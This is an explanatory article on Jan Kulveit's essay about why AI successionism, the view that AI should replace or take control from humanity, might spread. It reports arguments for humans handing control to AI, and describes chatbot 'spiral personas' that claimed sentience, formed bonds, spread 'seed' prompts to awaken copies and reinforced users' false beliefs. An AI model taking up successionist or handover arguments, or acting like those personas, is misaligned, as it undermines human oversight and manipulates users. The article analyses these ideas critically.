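# Jan Kulveit on the memetics of AI successionism

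## The essay and the view it tries to explain

AI successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence would be good, deserved or inevitable, and that people should welcome it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) tried to explain why the view might spread whether or not it is true. He argues that AI progress is painful to think about, and that a story in which humanity's replacement is noble or destined eases some of the pain. He published the essay on 28 October 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. LessWrong's editors later "curated" it, recommending it to the forum's whole readership. The editor who wrote the notice thought the subject important but admitted being confused about how to do this kind of thinking well.

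Kulveit came to AI from physics. According to the profile *Jan Kulveit* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he took his doctorate at Charles University in Prague and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before co-founding the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS). Charles University, in *Natural and artificial intelligence*, names him as coordinator of a group that uses methods from ecology, information theory and network science to study systems made up of both humans and AIs. He was also first author of *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human roles, and Kulveit and his colleagues argue that this loss could become irreversible without any sudden takeover.

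In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit looks at ideologies roughly as a biologist looks at a population, rather than asking, as most writers do, whether their claims are true or what some founding thinker meant. He largely leaves out the choices of individual people. He thinks those choices are real, but that other patterns become visible at a larger scale. Towards the end he gives his own opinion, that successionist ideologies are "both false and dangerous".

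### Memes and memetic fitness

A meme is an idea, story or practice that people copy from mind to mind, with variation. A recipe for chocolate cake is one example. A cook gets it from a friend, uses oil because there is no butter, and passes the new version on. Cooks copy some versions many times, while others are lost. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012), the basic step is a "noisy copy" from one brain to another, and successful memes multiply because each copy can be copied again. The recipe usually spreads along with birthdays, candles, a song and a mild disapproval of shop-bought cakes, and each of these gives people a reason to keep up the others. Memes that spread together and support one another in this way form a memeplex. Ideologies and religions are large memeplexes.

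Memetic fitness is how well an idea spreads and persists, not how good it is. A recipe for a mediocre cake that takes twenty minutes may spread much further than one for a better cake that takes two days. Kulveit writes that ideas can be fit because they improve the lives of the people who hold them, because they include an instruction to pass them on, as proselytising religions do, or because they suit social media algorithms. Replying to a critic under the essay, he gave the example of stopping at red lights, an idea that is everywhere because it is useful. Fitness alone therefore doesn't count against an idea. Kulveit's argument about successionism rests on one source of fitness, the relief of mental tension.

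Cultural evolution is change in a population's ideas and practices through variation, selection and transmission. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines culture very broadly, as any socially learned information, from skills to institutional rules. People inherit culture as well as genes, but they can learn something like a recipe from anyone, not only from their parents. Kulveit describes cultural evolution as a search in which huge numbers of people recombine and alter ideas at the same time. Most of the combinations fail to spread, but occasionally one suits a population's state of mind and catches on. He acknowledges that propagandists sometimes design an ideology deliberately, but thinks this is less common.

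Researchers have turned this picture into a working model for recipes. The simulation in *The Nonequilibrium Nature of Culinary Evolution* (2008) starts with a few recipes, then repeatedly copies one and swaps ingredients, favouring the fitter ones. When run until it had 1,200 recipes of 11 ingredients each, it agreed well with a French cookbook of the same size. Kulveit offers no comparable model for ideologies. His account is verbal, and its units are much vaguer than ingredients. Memetics is only one school in the study of cultural evolution, and it has not settled exactly what a meme is, as *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) notes.

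The vagueness does some harm, because if the only sign of an idea's fitness is that it has spread, then saying "it spread because it was fit" explains nothing. Kulveit avoids this circularity to the extent that he can name beforehand a feature that makes people adopt an idea, and others can check for that feature independently.

### What a successionist ideology is made of

In Kulveit's account, a new ideology consists mostly of old material. He sorts the material available to successionism into four groups, according to how each makes the end of humanity easier to accept, and illustrates them with quotations. The people he quotes supply some of this material, but their views differ a good deal and they are not necessarily successionists.

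Kulveit begins with ideas that devalue humanity: that people are cruel and irrational, that biological life is mostly suffering, and that we are only apes. As an example, he quotes a post by Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher: "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". He adds that some environmentalists express collective guilt over the treatment of nature and animals, and that others can twist this guilt into the claim that our replacement would be fair.

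Faggella is the clearest successionist in the essay. He organises a symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to take their place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the September 2025 meeting, where he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best carrier for it. Shapiro, a former believer, sums up Faggella's position in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. This argument rests more on a claim about where value lies than on contempt for humans as apes, and someone could accept it while thinking well of humans.

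The largest of Kulveit's groups raises the moral standing of AI. It draws partly on the long campaign against racism and cruelty to animals, through which many people have learned to distrust any preference for their own kind. Preferring humans to machines then looks like another prejudice. Vox reports that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of this prejudice, "speciesism", in 2015.

Another ingredient is the idea that AIs are our children. Kulveit quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines "our progeny", "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". For Moravec, succession is closer to inheritance than to defeat. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner at the University of Alberta, uses the same comparison: "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". In a Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*,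 David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Landymore's report on Price's essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, has a headline that goes well beyond Sutton's reply, which shows a readiness to accept extinction but not a hope for it.

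Kulveit also puts the physics of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in this group. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, founded the movement in 2022. He starts from Jeremy England's theory that matter with energy flowing through it tends to organise itself into forms that capture and dissipate more energy, and that life is one result. Verdon then uses a theorem of statistical physics by Jarzynski and Crooks to conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. He writes that e/acc should help this process along.

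The argument's last step is the weak one, because the theorem implies nothing about what is worth wanting. In its basic form, the theorem compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse, and the ratio grows exponentially with the entropy the process produces. Kulveit classes the argument as "axiological confusion" (axiology is the theory of value) and complains that most readers cannot tell this sort of reasoning from elaborate nonsense. Verdon is more indifferent than hostile to humanity. Vox quotes him as saying that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

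Kulveit next describes narratives of inevitability, which present human obsolescence as destiny rather than defeat. His example is *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. They argue that full automation is coming whatever anyone prefers, and that people can decide only between speeding it up and leaving somebody else to start it. This expresses no wish for humans to disappear, and a reader could accept it and still hope that people do very well out of automation. Kulveit's point is that others can build on this claim. He observes that fascism, communism and, in his view, basically every genocidal ideology have claimed to know where history was going.

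His remaining group is the celebration of power, speed and the victory of the strong over the weak, which he traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen adapts a passage by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist manifesto and co-wrote the Fascist one: "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Of Kulveit's groups, this one differs most from successionism. The same passage has those forces bowing "before man", and Andreessen later declares that humans will always be the masters of technology, which, taken literally, is the opposite of successionism. A successionist might still take from it a tone and a habit of siding with whoever is stronger.

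Kulveit does not think these materials explain much on their own. In the discussion under the essay, he wrote that many big ideologies claim to understand history, that concern for AIs has little force so far, and that misanthropy is unattractive. He concludes that something else must be helping successionism spread.

### Replacement, handover and transformation

Sigal Samuel, who reported on Faggella's symposium for Vox, defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir" and that we should hand the world over to it even if humanity goes extinct as a result. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept the end of humanity, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) cites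 the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who holds that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are an intermediate step. Teslo has overheard similar remarks in San Francisco, but does not think the position is common.

She distinguishes successionism from handoverism, the view that humanity should survive but hand control of its future to AI. The word is new enough that Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, was still introducing it to readers on 20 November 2026, describing it as a transfer of control that happens gently and by choice. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended one version, saying that if people could build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". That condition is demanding, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever know it had been met.

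Handoverism seems to have far more support than successionism among people who work on AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the view, but Williams does not believe him. Part of the support is resignation. An employee of a big AI lab told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no way around it and that it was still much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handoverism in *Being Against Handoverism*, but he thinks every alternative plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Someone who expects handover and dislikes it is neither a handoverist nor a successionist, since handoverists and successionists both recommend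 something.

Other people want humans themselves to change into something else. When a New York Times interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for some time and then said yes. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that he then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and to become immortal. In this view, our successors are posthumans, made by enhancing humans or copying human minds into computers.

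It is not always clear which of these views a person holds. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. Teslo thinks Musk has made peace with that possibility. The metaphor suggests replacement, but the post doesn't specify what would happen to humanity.

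Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's ideologies, objects to the word "successionism". Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word draws attention to people who want AIs to displace us and away from a larger camp that wants posthumans to do so. Torres divides the programme into two steps, first creating or becoming a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. People who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers this view hopeless because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted, so the humans would soon die out.

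This complaint about the label is fair, since "successionism" does suggest that AI is the only candidate. It is less fair to Samuel, whose article Torres cites as an example, because she reports that some of the symposium's guests were transhumanists who hope to keep some version of humanity going, and she distinguishes them from the rest. Torres also counts Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI as "pro-extinctionists" of the posthuman kind, citing Altman's belief that people must merge with machines to survive and Amodei's statement that digital minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. The charge therefore depends on a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and someone who doubts that prediction can want enhancement without wanting anybody replaced.

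Kulveit's essay is about replacement by AI, so his explanation does not cover everyone on Torres's list. He is not hostile to transformation as such. In the discussion under the essay, he guessed that people who reason carefully about the future usually arrive at "some combination of transhumanist ideas".

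## How discomfort about AI is said to help successionist ideas spread

The extra help, in Kulveit's view, comes from discomfort. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is an informal essay, but the argument at its centre has five premises:

1. Ideas that reduce a person's prediction errors tend to spread.
2. A conflict between two of a person's own models of the world is one such error, and the person feels it as cognitive dissonance.
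3. AI progress creates conflicts of this kind in many people at once.
4. Cultural evolution keeps recombining existing ideas, and it will find combinations that relieve a widespread conflict.
5. Successionism is one of these combinations.

If all five premises hold, successionism has an advantage in spreading that doesn't depend on whether it is true. Kulveit is very confident that strong enough dissonance will give rise to some ideology that relieves it, and he thinks the only open question is which one. The premises don't show how large successionism's advantage is, and some competing ideologies share it.

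### Prediction error and dissonance

Kulveit starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and works to reduce the errors in those predictions. He treats ideas as parts of the model that produces the predictions. An idea may spread because it helps people predict events (this kind of dark cloud brings rain) or change their surroundings (a rock breaks more easily if you hit it this way). It may also spread because it explains away a mismatch between what people see and what they firmly believe.

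The argument about ideology depends on prediction errors that arise within the brain. A commenter who knew only of errors between a model and the senses asked whether errors between two models were a standard part of the theory. The reply, apparently Kulveit's, was that most of the brain's layers predict the activity of another layer rather than raw sensation. When two higher-level models make contradictory predictions about the same layer, and the person can't drop either model, the error persists. The person feels this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. Kulveit compares it to a store of energy that new ideas can feed on, though this is only a metaphor, since he offers no way to measure the energy.

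The editor who curated the essay for LessWrong doubted that the clash is between predictions. People want to be the hero of the story, so the conflict seems to be between a wish and an expectation. Kulveit partly answers this in the essay, where he writes that people keep a model of themselves as fundamentally good. An AI researcher with such a model expects not to be helping to cause a disaster, and what she knows about AI risk contradicts that expectation. Some predictive-processing theorists go further and treat every wish as a prediction that the organism then acts to make true. This preserves the premise that the clash is between predictions, but "reducing prediction error" then covers both learning about the world and fooling oneself about it, and the theory adds little to the old observation that people believe what suits them.

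The experimental support for dissonance is also weaker than the theory's fame suggests. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a dull task, then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. The students who got one dollar later rated the task more highly than those who got twenty. Festinger argued that twenty dollars was reason enough to lie, but students who lied for one dollar could ease the conflict only by deciding that the task wasn't so bad. Psychologists call this method induced compliance. Many later versions vary how free people feel to refuse, rather than how much they are paid.

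David Vaidis and colleagues repeated one of those versions in 2024 with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. One group wrote an essay against their own opinion after being told that the choice was theirs, and another wrote the same kind of essay with little choice. The rest freely wrote on a neutral subject. If dissonance drives the change of mind, people who chose freely should shift further, because they have nobody else to blame. The study found no significant difference between high and low choice, but people who had argued against their own opinion did differ in attitude from those who had written the neutral essay.

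The failed replication weakens the best-known laboratory evidence for dissonance, but one such failure doesn't show that dissonance is unreal. Writing a short essay is also a poor model of pursuing a career. Still, the results fit a simpler explanation, that people persuade themselves by composing arguments. An AI researcher who often has to justify her work to friends and new recruits could talk herself into a rosy view of humanity's replacement without ever feeling distressed. Kulveit would then be right that she comes to hold this view, but discomfort would not be the cause.

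### What is uncomfortable about AI progress

Kulveit lists five sources of tension, beginning with the builder's dilemma. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument for AI risk, which is that it is hard to see why humans would stay in control of minds far more powerful than their own, or why the future would then reflect human values by default. They speed up the work anyway, which creates tension because almost nobody is willing to be the villain.

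Another source of discomfort is sadness at becoming obsolete. Even if nothing terrible happens, superior AIs would undermine much of what people value in their lives, including their intellectual and creative achievements, and Kulveit thinks people are already grieving this loss. People also dread a catastrophe, and because it is so unpleasant to think about, they have an incentive to play it down or reinterpret it. They fear ending up on the wrong side of history too, so they feel pressure to embrace whatever looks inevitable. Finally, people have learned from a few centuries of experience that technology generally makes life better, and warnings about AI clash with that belief.

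The builder's dilemma and the faith in progress involve beliefs that are hard to hold together, but a person can feel grief or dread about the future, painful as they are, without contradiction. Kulveit's second premise therefore covers only part of his list, and for the rest he needs the looser claim that people avoid painful thoughts.

One reader complained that only a small minority, those who both work in AI and accept that it is dangerous, have any dissonance to resolve. Someone replied that this was only one of five tensions and that the others probably affect many more people. That is a fair reading of the list, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Kulveit thinks a story that relieves the discomfort must make heroes of the people who work on AI, put them on the winning side of history, and promise a good future. Making heroes of AI workers doesn't relieve the discomfort of a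 nurse or a bus driver. His account is mainly about builders, and he would have to adapt it to explain why anyone else would find successionism attractive.

Another commenter thought Kulveit was projecting his own feelings. In this commenter's view, most successionists trust in progress so completely that they never seriously consider the downsides, and so never feel the fear or the sadness. Faith in progress would then prevent the tension instead of adding to it. Richard Sutton's calm remarks about AI as our children seem to fit this description, but someone whose beliefs had already soothed him would sound just as calm. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether the discomfort came before the belief, and Kulveit gives no individual histories that would show this.

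A self-described "Unionist", who hopes for some joining of humans and AI, is an awkward case for Kulveit's account. This commenter doesn't work in AI and claimed to be free of the temptations Kulveit describes. The commenter argued that if there are many easy ways to destroy civilisation, humans will find them before long with or without AI. In the commenter's view, a powerful AI could at least protect itself, so building one gives intelligence of some kind a better chance of surviving in the solar system. Kulveit could reply that this turns the dreaded catastrophe into a future where something survives, which is the sort of reframing he expects. But it is also an ordinary argument that someone could reach by thinking about the odds.

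### Stories that relieve the discomfort

Suppose a researcher improves the reasoning of large AI models and also accepts that such models may one day escape human control. She has several ways to ease the conflict between her work and this belief.

She could change what she does. Scott Alexander uses the name SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the proposal that people in her position should leave their company at once and explain their fears to the media and governments. Leaving would remove the conflict completely, but she would lose her job. She could instead change what she believes and decide that the risk is not that high. That is easy at first, but she knows the arguments and may find them harder to dismiss as the models improve. Or she could tell herself that safety work requires being close to the most advanced systems.

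The most popular story may be that it is better for the good guys to build powerful AI. Alexander, who opposes SURA, wants to leave room for what he calls "plan C". Under this plan, the responsible companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is functionally the same as the "openly domineering and jingoistic" plan he attributes to an American tech entrepreneur. Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should hurry. He may be too quick to equate them, because how a company uses its lead matters a great deal. But his comparison illustrates what Kulveit means by variation, since the same central idea is expressed in two moral tones that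 appeal to different people.

The "good guys" story meets all three of Kulveit's conditions. In it, the researcher is a hero, she is working with history because someone would build the technology anyway, and the future will be good if her side wins. Successionism also meets them, by changing only how she feels about humans losing control. She keeps her job and still believes the loss will happen, but she now sees it as the purpose of her work instead of a disaster.

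Successionism is much harder for a builder to accept, since she has to stop minding what happens to everyone she knows. Kulveit calls it a less common outcome of the search for a comforting story. But if she comes to think that no company can keep control of these systems, "the good guys should build it" no longer comforts her, while successionism comforts her as much as before. Kulveit doesn't say so, but if his account is right, successionism should gain ground among builders as they lose hope of staying in control, and checking whether it does would be a useful test.

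Researchers might also just give up. One commenter compared the prospect of AI takeover with death, which people deny, reinterpret as something meaningful, or accept as unavoidable, and thought acceptance was the most likely response to AI. A researcher who accepts takeover this way is no hero and doesn't expect a good future, but she gets the smaller relief of believing there is no point in struggling.

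Many stories could ease this discomfort, so dissonance can explain why some comforting idea spreads among AI researchers, but not why that idea is successionism. Kulveit argues for the dissonance explanation partly by ruling out others. He finds the ideas successionism draws on too weak to explain its spread, and he told a critic that successionism doesn't help people predict observations, manipulate the physical world or coordinate with one another. These arguments don't rule out that some people simply find the reasons for successionism convincing, a possibility Kulveit considers and thinks unlikely.

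The editor who curated the essay guessed that some of its value, though not all, would survive if it dropped the memetics and discussed only motivated reasoning, the habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already wants. Motivated reasoning explains why one researcher settles on a comfortable belief, while memetics would explain why many researchers who have never met settle on the same one, because they can pick up a story that others have already polished. To show that this happens, Kulveit would need evidence of copying, such as who took which phrase from whom, which his quotations don't provide.

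### Closeness to AI development

Kulveit expects the dissonance to grow as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most kinds of thinking) gets nearer, and to be stronger in people who are socially closer to its development. If dissonance drives the spread, successionism should be more common in AI labs than among the public, and more common now than when he published the essay.

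There is little evidence about how people view replacement itself. Teslo's impression that few people in San Francisco want it is based on what she heard in her first three weeks there. According to Parekh, Alexander believes that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

For handover, Teslo at least gives an estimate. According to Parekh's fuller account, the 30 to 40 per cent refers to the AI safety community outside the labs, and the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Kulveit would predict that difference if handover counted as succession. But the estimate is one newcomer's guess, and it includes both people who welcome a benevolent AI ruler and people who are resigned to one.

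The public's views look very different. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a Blue Rose Research poll of a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults. In it, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent took a negative view of an AI-run future, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI, and 58 per cent would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Subtracting these figures from Teslo's estimate would not give the size of the gap, because the questions differ and some respondents were unsure. The figures also concern who should run the world, rather than whether humans should go on living in it.

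People who defend handover give reasons that have little to do with despising humanity. Alexander argues that humans should keep putting their own interests first, and that AIs which share those interests may serve them better than human rulers do. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that have been well tested and can revise their values through reflection. Someone could hold either view out of concern for human welfare, without wanting AI to replace anyone.

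The dispute became public on 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI. The usual comparison is with self-driving cars. Once they are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains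 its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and insisting that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz thought the denial matched all of Amodei's earlier public statements, and objected to Axios's framing because anyone who uses an AI coding tool already lets it make some decisions. Williams bases his disbelief on Amodei's writing and on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. The remarks about life-critical cases are compatible with the denial, because a hospital can let an AI choose a treatment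 without letting it govern. They are very weak evidence about whether Amodei would accept the replacement of humanity.

Other people just as close to the technology openly reject handover. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz also lists Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, who both work at leading labs, among the opponents. Such statements are easy to make, especially for a company's leaders. Mills found that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions feeds a public backlash, and OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic. Still, working closely with AI evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same view.

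Many reports from inside the industry sound like resignation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, speaks of a "silent consensus" that AI will displace humans as the driving force of society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think the outcome is good. Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has met people who build AI and want some outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. In an interview that Teslo describes, Tao Lin of Anthropic's safeguards team predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable, and agreed that people should be angry at him and everyone else developing AI.

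This is good evidence for one part of Kulveit's argument but fits poorly with another. The builders who want someone to stop them are plainly in conflict with themselves, as he predicted. But they haven't adopted a story in which they are heroes and the future is good. They share only that story's sense of inevitability. Kulveit could answer that they are still searching for such a story, but he could say that at any time, so the answer would be stronger if he said how long the search should take.

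Even a clear gradient could have explanations other than dissonance. People who work at AI labs know more about the systems than the public does, and may expect AI to take control because they have seen what it can do. They also chose the work, and someone who already liked the idea of machine successors would be keener to build them. Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who suggests that organisations that bet on AI have prospered, and so they converge on bringing it about faster and giving more of themselves to it.

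Following one person over time avoids some of these problems. In 2015 Elon Musk feared that humans would end up as AI's pet Labradors. He later founded an AI company, and by 2026, in Parekh's account, he had come to accept that outcome. This is the order Kulveit would expect, with fear first, then building AI, then peace of mind. But Musk also watched AI improve enormously in those years, and he may simply have concluded that he couldn't prevent the outcome.

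## AI systems as carriers of ideas, and gradual disempowerment

Until recently, only people could take up an idea, reword it and pass it on. Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that language models can now do this too. In conversation, a language model can present an AI persona, a character with recognisable traits and beliefs. The persona can express those beliefs, argue for them and sometimes act on them. Unlike a book or website, a model can also reword an idea and send it to another model without any person reading it.

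Kulveit thinks that selection pushes these personas in opposite directions. Where nobody moderates them, personas last if people give them time, money or protection, and claiming consciousness, forming emotional bonds and appearing vulnerable helps them get these. AI companies want their products to seem harmless, so they often instruct them to deny being conscious and to sound content with their work. Kulveit placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in the middle because they granted that succession was possible in theory but stressed protecting humans.

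Kulveit therefore thinks that AIs mostly spread milder ideas related to successionism, such as human-AI partnership or the moral standing of AI. Someone can believe that AIs deserve moral consideration without wanting them to replace humans. He claims only that successionist ideas will spread more easily where they overlap with what AIs already tell people, and he admits that the overall effect is unclear.

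### The spiral personas of 2025

Kulveit's example of the unmoderated kind is the "spiral personas", which Lopez (2025) named in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* for their frequent use of the spiral as a symbol of AI unity and self-awareness. She searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for people who believed they had awakened a chatbot. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority began with OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o.

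Typically, the user introduced the persona online with a long manifesto the persona had written, and the two then posted as a pair. Many pairs soon began sharing short prompts, called seeds, meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Other pairs founded forums, campaigned for AI rights, or published texts in the hope that future models would train on them. Some personas drafted plans for a successor to present-day civilisation. Lopez thought these plans were very silly. She judged most of the relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs, but she also found many that seemed benign.

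All this matches Kulveit's description, but he wrote it with these personas in mind, so the match doesn't test it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. Kulveit would expect this if the claims hold people's attention, but long conversations might also lead to the claims by weakening a model's safeguards. The study included only people who reported harm, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary users.

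One commenter on Lopez's post objected to the comparison with parasites. The commenter argued that people who spread these texts presumably believe a sentient being needs their help, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism and not very mysterious. Similarly, an account of Christianity as a text that replicates by infecting people would leave out that Christians think it is true. Another commenter replied that the variants that spread best will contain claims to sentience and rights, whether or not the AIs have them. That may well be so, but the reason is that people find such claims moving.

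Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors on gradual disempowerment, takes the comparison further in *Persona Parasitology*. He argues that the replicator is the underlying meme, and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads.

Ideas can also pass from one model to the next through training data. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes presented a volatile persona called Sydney. Milička and Bednářová (2026) write in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* that Sydney's texts and other people's writing about it entered the training data of later models. They had 12 models from five companies write as Sydney, in one condition with only the name as instruction. People did much of the work of spreading the persona, since users and journalists published the original conversations.

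### Why culture has mostly suited people

These small cases bear on a much larger worry. In their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of the three could run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. AI could also give the state new influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for them to organise and object. Kulveit and his colleagues think this could happen even if every AI did what its designers intended, and that it could end in extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted AI progress.

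The argument about culture has the same form. People have always made culture, passed it on and been its audience. To survive, an idea therefore had to be short enough to remember, appealing enough to repeat, and not so damaging that the community holding it fell apart. These limits, which nobody designed, kept culture roughly in line with human needs.

AI could take over each of the human roles in culture. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes AIs producing stories and music, choosing which ideas reach which people, and standing in for friends, therapists and debating partners. Kulveit and his colleagues add that AI could speed up cultural change, giving societies less time to learn which new ideas are harmful.

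Whether the old limits fail depends on what kind of thing a language model is. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reviews two positions. Farrell, Gopnik and others compare large models to markets and the printing press, which reorganise what people have made. Brinkmann and others hold that machines are changing how culture varies and spreads, and what survives. If models are more like printing presses, people still produce and receive the ideas, and the limits mostly hold. Kulveit's argument depends on models passing ideas to one another for long stretches without people in between.

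### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit developed the point in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026). In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. An epidemic was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year or so about 40,000 people had starved. The survivors had to ask the colonists for help. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, because it destroyed the community that carried it.

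He compares this with a trade-off in epidemiology. A disease that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly, as Ebola does, so diseases face some pressure to be less deadly. The pressure disappears when a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, because the virus can survive without the second species. Kulveit fears that people could become the second species for ideas that circulate mainly among AIs.

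A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an idea ruins everyone who adopts it, so quickly that no human believer ever passes it on. Among people alone, it disappears after one generation. Now suppose AIs can carry it too, and each AI carrier meets six others before losing its memory, with a one-in-five chance of passing the idea to each. Each carrier then produces an average of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new carriers, so 100 carriers become 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 619, after ten rounds. If each carrier meets only four others, the average is 0.8 and about 11 carriers remain after ten rounds. When the average is above one, the idea persists whatever happens to its human believers. The calculation assumes an endless supply of AIs that haven't met the idea, an idea that never changes, and no interference from the people who run the computers.

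For now, people usually still play some part when AI systems spread ideas. Kulveit gives the example of Google's AI, which in 2024 suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. It had picked up the idea from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and soon AIs were citing her article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

The old limit was also looser than the Xhosa case suggests. One commenter mentioned China's toxic immortality elixirs, which people took for centuries. An idea can kill many of its believers and still survive if the harm is slow or hard to trace. Another commenter thought successionism would have this advantage, because no group of early believers will visibly suffer for it and put others off.

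### Disempowerment that feels like progress

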